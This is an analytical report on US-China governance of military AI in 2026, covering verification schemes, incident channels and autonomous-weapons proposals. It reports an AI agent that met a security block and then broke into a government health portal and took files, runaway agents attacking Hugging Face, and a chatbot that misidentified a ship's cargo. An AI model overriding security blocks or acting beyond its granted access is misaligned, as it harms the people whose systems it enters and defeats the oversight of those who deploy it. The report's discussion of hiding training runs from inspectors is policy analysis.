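In spring 2026 the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an error involving AI. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated in the military that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN made the case public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

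*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), on the shipping news site gCaptain, summarizes CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. The military began preparing to intercept the ship, aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board. Officials called off the operation after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence.

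CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. One called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its requests for comment. Wang Zhiyuan says a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about the incident. Neither government has publicly confirmed it.

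Later coverage adds little confirmation because it repeats CNN, and its details vary. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Schuler attributes it to the chatbot. Wang Zhiyuan writes that the report described the ship as delivering the parts to Iran and that a senior analyst caught the error, but neither detail is in Schuler's summary. Wang also notes that Chinese and American officials met two days after CNN's story and soon agreed to set up an AI incident channel, but neither government has linked the two events.

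The claim that the episode nearly started a war is one person's judgement. Boarding the ship would have been a serious affront to China, and the crew or a nearby Chinese warship might have resisted. But Beijing might only have protested furiously, particularly once the Americans found no nuclear components. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that an AI error led to aircraft being launched.

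The Lima statement would not have prevented any of this, because no one was considering using nuclear weapons. People were also in control at every stage. An analyst asked the question and circulated the answer, and officers ordered the preparations. The chatbot's error got past them because its familiar format made it look like ordinary intelligence work. Schuler reports CNN's finding that American military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

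The best argument for keeping people involved is that they did eventually stop the operation. They could do so because they had the original intelligence and enough time to read it. A leader considering a launch on warning might have only a summary and ten minutes to decide. Human control over that decision would be much less useful if the leader could not see how the system had reached its conclusion.

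The case would have been more dangerous if the boarding had gone ahead. Chinese officers trained in war control tend to see military moves as deliberate, and might have taken the boarding for a calculated American test of China's resolve. If the United States had then explained that a chatbot had made a mistake, it would have sounded like an excuse.

China could make the same kind of error. The PLA is interested in using generative AI for intelligence work, according to Recorded Future (2025), an American threat intelligence company that studied military articles, patent applications and procurement records. A Chinese analyst could just as easily turn a chatbot's guess about an American ship into a polished report. Whether anyone senior checked the original evidence would depend partly on how safe junior officers felt telling their commanders that an operation already under way rested on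 a mistake.

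## China's proposals on autonomous weapons and the problem of verification

Six years before Biden and Xi met in Lima, China proposed limits on weapons that kill without a human decision. It made the proposal under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers and whose members decide by consensus. China had already backed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016).

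On 13 April 2018, Chinese delegates told a UN expert group that they wanted a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They stressed that the ban would cover only use, so states could still develop and build the weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, as CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) pointed out.

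### Five characteristics at once

The delegation's 2018 paper gave five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, and the legal site Lawfare called the definition very narrow. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them as the marks of an "unacceptable" weapon:

- It carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out a task.
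- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2022 China proposed a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Very few weapons, real or planned, would qualify.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Learns |
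|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old anti-personnel mine that never deactivates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone that circles until it detects a radar, then dives on it | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design | No | No |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Yes | No, the crew supervises | No | No | No |
| Drone swarm that adapts in combat but obeys a recall order | Yes | Not entirely | No | No | Yes |

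The landmine comes closest to being banned, and it escapes only because it cannot learn. A designer could exempt a far more capable machine by adding a stop command or a list of permitted targets. The stop command would not have to work in battle, because the 2022 paper does not address the case where an enemy disables it by jamming a swarm's radio link.

Few commanders would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it might turn on their own troops and they could not call it off. The laws of war also already prohibit weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The PLA would therefore give up almost nothing under the proposed ban.

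The 2022 paper also describes an "acceptable" category, for weapons that always remain under human control, that people can suspend at any time and that comply with the laws of war. Many possible weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable under these definitions. A lethal weapon either has or lacks each of the other four characteristics, which gives 16 combinations. One is unacceptable and at most two are acceptable, depending on whether the weapon may learn, so at least 13 fit neither category. Some of these are unlikely in practice, but they include the radar-hunting drone if nobody can recall it, and armies already use weapons of that kind.

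Taken literally, the "acceptable" category is stricter than some PLA theory. The decision centres that Sheng Fei and co-authors imagined in *PLA Daily* would act without waiting for orders, and people could not suspend them if the network failed. But the paper lets each country choose its own measures "based on their own national situation", so the PLA would judge its own compliance.

### China's reasons

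China says the treaty's members did not write it to prohibit all conventional weapons. It divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, the same cycle that PLA theorists want to speed up, and argues that autonomy in one part need not make a weapon indiscriminate. In its view, a reconnaissance drone that flies itself raises no humanitarian problem if it has no part in the killing. China adds that autonomy helps weapons survive on the battlefield, that much of the technology has civilian uses, and that a general ban would weaken legitimate defence.

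Much of this is reasonable. A rule against all autonomy would forbid a ship from automatically shooting down a missile that arrives in 33 seconds. China also asks negotiators to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons that attack people from those that attack equipment. Those distinctions could support a useful ban, for example on machines that select and attack people without human approval, but China does not draw that conclusion. Its model is the protocol on blinding lasers, which CCW members adopted in 1995, before such lasers were widely used.

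### What China has signed and voted for

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a CCW review conference. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called the paper the country's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI, according to Xinhua (2021). Li also said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", as South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported. Chinese spokespeople have accused the United States of this ever since.

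The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, mostly concerns civilian AI. It calls for AI to remain under human control, for tests matched to a system's level of risk, and for every country to have an equal right to develop the technology. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. On military AI, it asks countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible", but it provides no way for one state to verify what another is doing.

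China's record of signatures and votes is more mixed than Beijing's supporters or critics tend to suggest. The table lists UN votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Text | China | United States | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to action, military AI summit in The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed | More than 50 states |
| Nov 2023 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | For | 164–5–8 |
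| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for action, Seoul summit | Did not endorse | Endorsed | More than 60 states |
| Dec 2024 | General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Not among the opponents | Not among the opponents | 166–3–15 |
| Autumn 2025 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against | 156–5–8 |
| Autumn 2025 | UN committee resolution on military AI | For | Against | 163–5–5 |
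| Autumn 2025 | UN committee resolution on AI in nuclear command | Abstained | Against | 115–8–44 |
| Feb 2026 | Pathways to action, A Coruña summit | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 45 states |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Did not sign | Did not sign | 6 states, 10 companies |

The 2025 votes in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, come from the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The full Assembly later adopted the resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

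The three summits belong to a series on responsible military AI. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counted 40 endorsements soon after the A Coruña meeting, and the list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that about a third of the countries attending agreed to the text, and that some hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies.

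China supports general statements about military AI more readily than texts on particular weapons. It voted for the broad 2025 resolution on military AI but abstained on the one about nuclear command, a year after the Lima statement on human control. The United States, which had made the same promise in Lima, voted against the nuclear command resolution. The vote record does not include China's reason for abstaining, but Chinese officials may not have wanted a UN text to define what their promise required.

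China also prefers to negotiate where it has a veto. In its 2022 paper, it insists that talks on acceptable and unacceptable weapons stay within the mandate of the CCW expert group, whose members decide by consensus. China can wait there because other states have done the blocking. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards possible treaty talks. Two months later a majority of CCW members wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but after a night of concessions, members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left open. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames Russia, which refused the word "negotiate", and the United States. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer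 robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a similar account.

China (2025) told CCW members that its approach to military AI was "responsible and constructive". In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a senior Chinese diplomat, called at the United Nations for stronger multilateral arms control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). China's description of its approach has some basis when its position is compared with the American and Russian votes of 2025. But China has yet to accept a rule on autonomous weapons that would constrain anything the PLA is known to want, and it has not proposed a way for outsiders to check compliance.

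### Why China keeps its nuclear forces secret

China's record on nuclear weapons is the best guide to how it might treat inspections of AI. It has never published the size of its arsenal, and it stopped reporting its stocks of civil plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after 2017. It has also refused to join three-way arms talks with the United States and Russia. In 2020 its arms-control chief, Fu Cong, said China would join at once if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. Chinese and American officials held rare talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

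Chinese officials argue that the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should cut first, and that other countries learn more from a clear promise not to use nuclear weapons first than from a warhead count. Their main argument is that openness favours the stronger side. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles and its rival has 100, and each needs two missiles to destroy a launcher whose location it knows. If both reveal where their launchers are, the stronger country can destroy its rival's entire deterrent with 200 missiles and still have 800. The weaker one can destroy only 50 of the 1,000, even if it fires all its missiles.

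This is a strong argument against revealing locations but a much weaker one against revealing totals, because a country could declare 600 warheads without helping anyone find them. Secrecy about totals also gives American planners reason to prepare for the worst, since they do not know how far China's build-up will go. And as China approaches the 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon expects by 2030, Beijing will find it harder to claim to be weak.

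China accepts inspection under some conditions. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has admitted its inspectors, who can visit declared sites in every member state. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognized nuclear powers to bring into force an Additional Protocol with the IAEA, though this does not open its weapons programme to inspection. In 2025 it voted for a UN resolution on openness about conventional arms. These arrangements apply to many countries, and none requires China to reveal a force it relies on for its survival.

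The treaty banning nuclear tests is the most revealing case. In the negotiations of the 1990s, China resisted letting one country's satellite intelligence trigger an inspection of another, because few countries had good satellites. Under the compromise, an inspection needs 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member executive council. China and the United States signed the treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it cannot enter into force until both do. The treaty's inspectors therefore cannot investigate American accusations that China has conducted a covert test.

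### Four ways to check an AI agreement

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify a limit on powerful AI. Each would give a rival different information about China's national power.

Counting chips is the simplest method. Each government would declare its advanced chips by serial number and location, and inspectors would check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the declared chips were missing, a check of only 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one gap. The method would miss chips that a government never declared, so inspectors would also need production records from the factories. An honest Chinese declaration would reveal how many chips the country's own factories can make and its total computing power, which Chinese officials treat as part of national strength. It would also have to include any banned Nvidia chips that military units have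 acquired, and American negotiators would have to decide in advance whether to punish China for admitting that it has them.

Inspecting data centres would show how well a country uses its chips. Satellite images can already show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Inside, inspectors could check how many chips are linked together, which matters because training a large model needs a tightly connected cluster, while running one for customers does not. They might also learn that the PLA rents computing time there, and where an attacker could cut the power. Since the Five-Year Plan ties major infrastructure to defence, Chinese security officials could object to inspections even at commercial sites.

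Reporting training runs would require companies to declare how much computation they used on each large model. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, an American computer scientist, proposed a way to check such declarations. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would later give a record of the whole run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. This would catch a developer who lied about a declared run, but it would not detect a run on undeclared machines, because inspectors would have no snapshots or record to compare.

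A country might need few machines to hide a forbidden training run. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, China's 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity could reach it in about 13 hours at full speed. One per cent of that capacity would need 53 days, or a little over five months at a more realistic third of full speed. A 1 per cent error in a count of chips could therefore be enough to hide a forbidden model.

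Training records would also show how much ability a laboratory gets from each unit of computation. This may be the most valuable secret for Chinese developers, who have relied on better algorithms to make up for their shortage of chips.

Testing finished models is the most direct way to measure their capabilities. Inspectors would question a model to see whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The results would show how far one country was behind the other and where a model was easiest to deceive. Tests of civilian models would reveal less about China than about the United States, because companies such as DeepSeek already publish models that anyone can download and test. This does not apply to military models, and a government could submit a weak model while withholding a stronger one.

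None of the four methods would show whether a drone waits for a person's approval before it fires, so they are much better suited to verifying limits on the training of very powerful models than to verifying China's proposed rules on autonomous weapons.

Openness about AI would favour the stronger side less clearly than openness about missiles does. Disclosing how many chips a country has does not let a rival destroy them, although revealing the location of its data centres would help an attacker. The side that is behind may also gain more from the exchange, because it learns whether the leader is really holding back. The drawback for China would be largely political, since disclosure would publicly confirm the size of the American lead. Chinese leaders who care about China's international rank would mind that more than those who care about AI accidents.

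### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

The cheapest way to count chips would be to have them transmit data that helps locate them. A chip could exchange signed messages with computers at known locations, and the delay would show its maximum distance from each one, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced a bill to require location checks in exported AI chips, mainly to stop smuggling.

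Beijing reacted that summer. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to be weak enough to sell to China under American export rules, but Washington blocked it in April 2025 before relenting in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking functions and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence with the accusation. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and by late August Nvidia had reportedly asked suppliers to stop work on it.

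The accusation suited the Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and that may have been the main motive. But the fear behind it is understandable. If chips had to prove their location to Washington, the American government would learn where China's computing centres are, and a remote switch would let an American president turn those centres off in a crisis. The United States kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its telephone networks because of similar fears.

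The episode makes an arms control agreement based on monitoring inside American chips unlikely. Washington would find monitoring inside Chinese chips just as unacceptable. A separate device might work better if engineers from both countries designed it, each side could take samples apart, and the host country chose at random which ones to install. Developing it would take years of joint technical work on chip security, one of the subjects on which the two governments trust each other least.

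### Scientists who want verifiable limits

Some of China's best-known computer scientists want limits on AI that outsiders can check. They have joined the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings between Chinese and Western researchers that began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. In Venice that September, participants called for research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on red lines that could be verified.

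The Chinese signatories are established figures in China. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi, who wants safety to come first in work on superintelligence, has served on a UN advisory body on AI. Several of the signatories helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes.

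Chinese policy reflects the scientists' warnings about danger more than their proposals for verification. Officials wrote about loss of control in the 2024 safety framework, six months after the Beijing meeting, and Xi raised it in July 2026. The scientists may have influenced this, but officials were reading the same foreign debates and could have taken up the subject without them. Chinese authorities would run the monitoring that Xi asked for, and his government has not adopted the proposal that other states should be able to check the results.

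The scientists also have little visible influence over the armed forces. Xue's committee advises civilian ministries, and PLA authors have their own literature on AI risk. Inspectors would probably need the Central Military Commission's consent to enter a computing centre with military customers.

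## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

China and the United States have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of incidents and, according to one American cabinet member, to keep people involved in military decisions. None of their AI agreements lets either government check what the other is doing. Official talks began in Geneva in 2024, lapsed for more than two years and resumed in September 2026 as part of a trade negotiation.

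### Geneva, May 2024

Xi and Biden agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to the Chinese state television programme *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A Turning Point for US-China AI?", CCTV, 2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* instead describes the meeting as being about military uses and calls it a "mismatch". Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

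The two sides also had different goals for the dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens Beijing's approach to the earlier US-China climate talks, in which cooperation on one subject helped steady the whole relationship. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. In their accounts of the meeting, the White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions.

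The two governments never held a second round. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed six months later, but it came out of a meeting between the leaders.

### A new start inside the trade talks

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

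Each side had its own explanation of why the other was willing to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, told CNBC that he did not think there would be discussions if China were ahead in AI. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he planned to write American practices and values into the safeguards and then "roll those out to the world". Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

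Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the Americans had proposed an AI incident alert system, that Beijing had not said whether it accepted, and that both sides had kept chip export controls off the agenda. Bessent, however, told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, and that he wanted protocols covering runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal.

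The Chinese commerce ministry waited until 24 September and announced less. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson described the New York talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations and did not mention a hotline. By calling the talks the first, the ministry treated the Geneva meeting as part of a separate, earlier process.

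Including AI in the trade talks gives it regular meetings and negotiators whom both leaders trust. But AI now shares an agenda with tariffs and farm goods, and finance and trade ministries do not run the military systems and frontier models that might cause an incident.

### What the two governments published in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he said at the White House that AI development should always be under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs. The two governments again published separate texts afterwards. Beijing's was Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the US Reach Eight Points of Consensus"), and Washington's was the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) quotes the AI passages of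 the White House text in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

| Subject | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Artificial intelligence" (*rengong zhineng*) | "Super intelligence", or "SI" |
| Dialogue | A China-US AI dialogue on risks and benefits | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
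| Incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |

The AI agreement is the seventh of eight points on Beijing's list. Below the list, Beijing added that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although an AI error in a military system might concern both.

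The texts match closely on the main commitments but differ over the technology's name. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House stated that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". On 29 September Trump ordered American agencies to adopt the term, saying that "artificial" means fake. Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence" in both English and Chinese. Its English bulletin on the summit announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence (AI)" and did not mention a change of name.

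Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at almost everything. American officials now use "super intelligence", written as two words, for any AI, including the chatbot that misread the cargo ship's manifest. A future agreement to limit superintelligence in the researchers' sense would therefore need a new English word or a definition. Chinese negotiators have a similar problem with *anquan*, which can mean safety from accidents or security against threats. Both governments can agree to a statement about "SI safety" while thinking of different systems and different dangers.

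### Shenzhen and the missing November round

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue.

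Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In Xinhua's Chinese account, Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI *anquan* risks and to keep AI under human control, the formula that CCTV had quoted from his July speech in Shanghai. Trump named farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng*, "super intelligence", as areas for cooperation. Xinhua used Trump's term when reporting his words and "AI" when reporting Xi's. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". Xinhua reported no result from the AI dialogue and did not mention the incident channel.

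It is unclear whether the November round took place. In a Caixin essay on 24 November, five days after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government appears to have announced a meeting, a list of participants or a result. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, where Bessent had said in September the next session would be held, or the leaders' own exchange may have replaced it. China's commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Both governments were eager to show progress and would have had good reason to announce an AI round as well, so their silence suggests that it was delayed or produced little.

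The status of the channel is also uncertain. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV around the start of October that he understood it was already running. More than a month later, Bessent said the two governments were still setting it up, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Bessent is negotiating the channel, so his account deserves more weight.

### Bessent's account of a military understanding

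The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a role for people in military decisions. The Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes three versions of the commitment with different consequences.

The widest version of the rule is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would forbid a ship's missile defence from firing in automatic mode, which both navies need. A narrower version is that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would allow the missile defence but might forbid an operation in which drone swarms choose their own targets for days. The narrowest is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would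 let a commander approve an attack and leave the fighting to machines, so it would allow the largely autonomous third stage that Sheng Fei and co-authors described in *PLA Daily*.

No published Chinese text appears to confirm any of the three. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions, and the four Chinese participants it lists, Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming, are all civilians. The White House does not seem to have published the wording either. The Lima statement was much firmer because each government published a matching sentence.

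Bessent probably did not invent the exchange. Xi had repeated that AI must stay under human control, and a Chinese defence spokesperson had called in March for human control of all relevant weapon systems, so Xi could easily have agreed if Trump raised the subject. Beijing may have left the exchange out because it thought the general principle was enough, or because it did not want to commit the PLA through a meeting that no officer is known to have attended. Until Beijing publishes its own statement, the understanding rests on an American official's account.

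### What counts as an incident

The September texts do not define an incident. Berkowitz immediately noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nearly eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Three real cases and one hypothetical case show how much these details matter.

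| Case | What happened | What the texts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Australian health data, June 2026 | An OpenAI agent that met a security block broke into a government health portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server | Whether a failure in a third country concerns China |
| Hugging Face | Runaway AI agents attacked a platform that hosts open-source AI tools | Whether an attack on a company counts |
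| Chinese cargo ship, spring 2026 | A chatbot's error led American forces to prepare a boarding | Whether military errors belong to this channel or to the planned memorandum |
| Invented: a Chinese model that anyone can download | Criminals use it to attack American banks | Whether it is an AI incident if the model did what its users asked |

Companies usually learn of an incident first, so the speed of a warning depends on them. Neither government can pass on news that a laboratory has not yet reported to it. OpenAI apologized publicly for the Australian break-in on 28 September, more than two months after it happened. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said that laboratories must answer for what they do, but neither side has published a rule telling companies when to report. Once a government has been told, it must decide how much to disclose. An American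 official who described exactly how an agent had escaped might give China a method of attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in a 1971 agreement. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war, and to give notice if its warning systems detected unidentified objects. The agreement could be short because everyone recognizes a nuclear explosion. An AI system's escape from control has no equally clear sign, and the first symptom may look like an ordinary hack.

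That ambiguity is also the best argument for the channel. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, warns that two mistrustful powers could easily read a cyber incident caused by AI as deliberate escalation. For example, a Chinese official who finds an American AI agent inside a power company's network might think an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington would send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, and a false one to cover up 30 per cent of attacks, then receiving a warning would lower the official's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 25 per cent. If Washington were equally likely to send a warning in either case, receiving one would not change the estimate.

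On the same figures, if no warning arrives, the chance that the incident was an attack rises to about 88 per cent. This is a drawback of the channel. Silence meant little when nobody expected a call, but now it makes an honest government look guilty if it has not yet noticed its own accident. A deadline for warnings would help, because the official would know how long to wait before drawing conclusions.

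### What each side proposes and refuses

The fullest Chinese list of proposals comes from an account affiliated with state television, so it probably reflects official thinking without binding anyone. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?") cites people involved in the negotiations, who said that lack of time in September had pushed the specific issues to November. The account suggests three subjects:

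- **Risk grades.** The two sides should agree on what makes a risk major and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control.
- **Reporting rules.** They should settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side does not.
- **Wider participation.** China should take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries should be heard.

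Common grades would determine whose models come under scrutiny. A definition based on the computing power used in training would cover mostly American models, while one that included any dangerous model the public can download would cover many Chinese ones. China would also have to decide whether to propose political content as a risk, since its domestic use of *anquan* (safety or security) includes it.

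Reporting rules would burden the two countries differently. The failures that became public in 2026 were largely American, partly because American journalists and companies disclosed them, so Washington would have more embarrassing reports to send. Beijing would have to reveal failures that might otherwise stay secret, which it has usually resisted more strongly.

The Trump administration is least likely to accept the proposal for wider participation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control and global governance of AI. During the Washington summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Earlier that month he had told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer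 from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Washington prefers groups whose members it can choose. When the United States signed an AI declaration with nine other countries in November, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles, Yicai reported on 16 November.

The United States also tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, rather than delaying them for the AI dialogue. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing time. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them. A few days later Washington put several Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist, according to a Caixin headline.

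Abiri argues that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods comes close to this, but exchanging methods is much easier than agreeing to require them. Abiri notes that an idea that is now American policy stands in the way of such an agreement.

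### Which agreements cost the least power

The record supports the inference that the United States and China first reach agreements that don't reduce either side's national power, and that limits on computing or on powerful models are the hardest to agree on. Neither government has stated this. The reductions in national power shown in the table are estimates.

| Subject | Cost in national power | Position in early December 2026 |
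|---|---|---|
| A human decision on nuclear use | Almost none, as neither leader is likely to delegate it | Agreed in 2024 |
| Talks about risks and benefits | None | Agreed, with one meeting confirmed in 2026 |
| Incident channel | Some secrecy and embarrassment | Agreed, without published rules |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Little, if approving the whole operation is enough | Agreed, according to Bessent |
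| Risk grades and reporting deadlines | Moderate, depending on the definitions | Proposed by Chinese commentators |
| Chip export controls | The United States would give up a lead | Left out of the New York talks, then tightened |
| Limits on computing or on the strongest models | One side would lose rank, or the chance to gain it | No known negotiation |

The simpler explanation that governments begin with whatever is easiest to write down does not fit well. They chose the channel even though nobody has yet managed to define an AI incident, while a ban on training models above a fixed number of operations would take one sentence. Verification is a stronger rival explanation, because limits on computing need inspectors and the channel does not. Verification problems are hard to separate from concern about relative power, since inspections would themselves reveal how strong each country is.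 Chip controls help to distinguish the two. Washington could relax its controls without inspecting anything in China, but it refuses because it would lose an advantage.

The Cold War comparison supports the same conclusion. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963 and on accident warnings in 1971. They signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. This is only one precedent, and the two countries also agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in the same summer as the hotline. But that ban let both keep testing underground.

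Limits on computing power are awkward to negotiate because they can either preserve or erase the American lead. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 40, so that China scores 40 on an index that gives the leader 100. A freeze would hold China at 40 while it lasted, which Beijing would dislike. A ceiling of 120 units for each country would let China catch up completely, which Washington would dislike. The incident channel does not limit computing power, so it leaves China's score unchanged.

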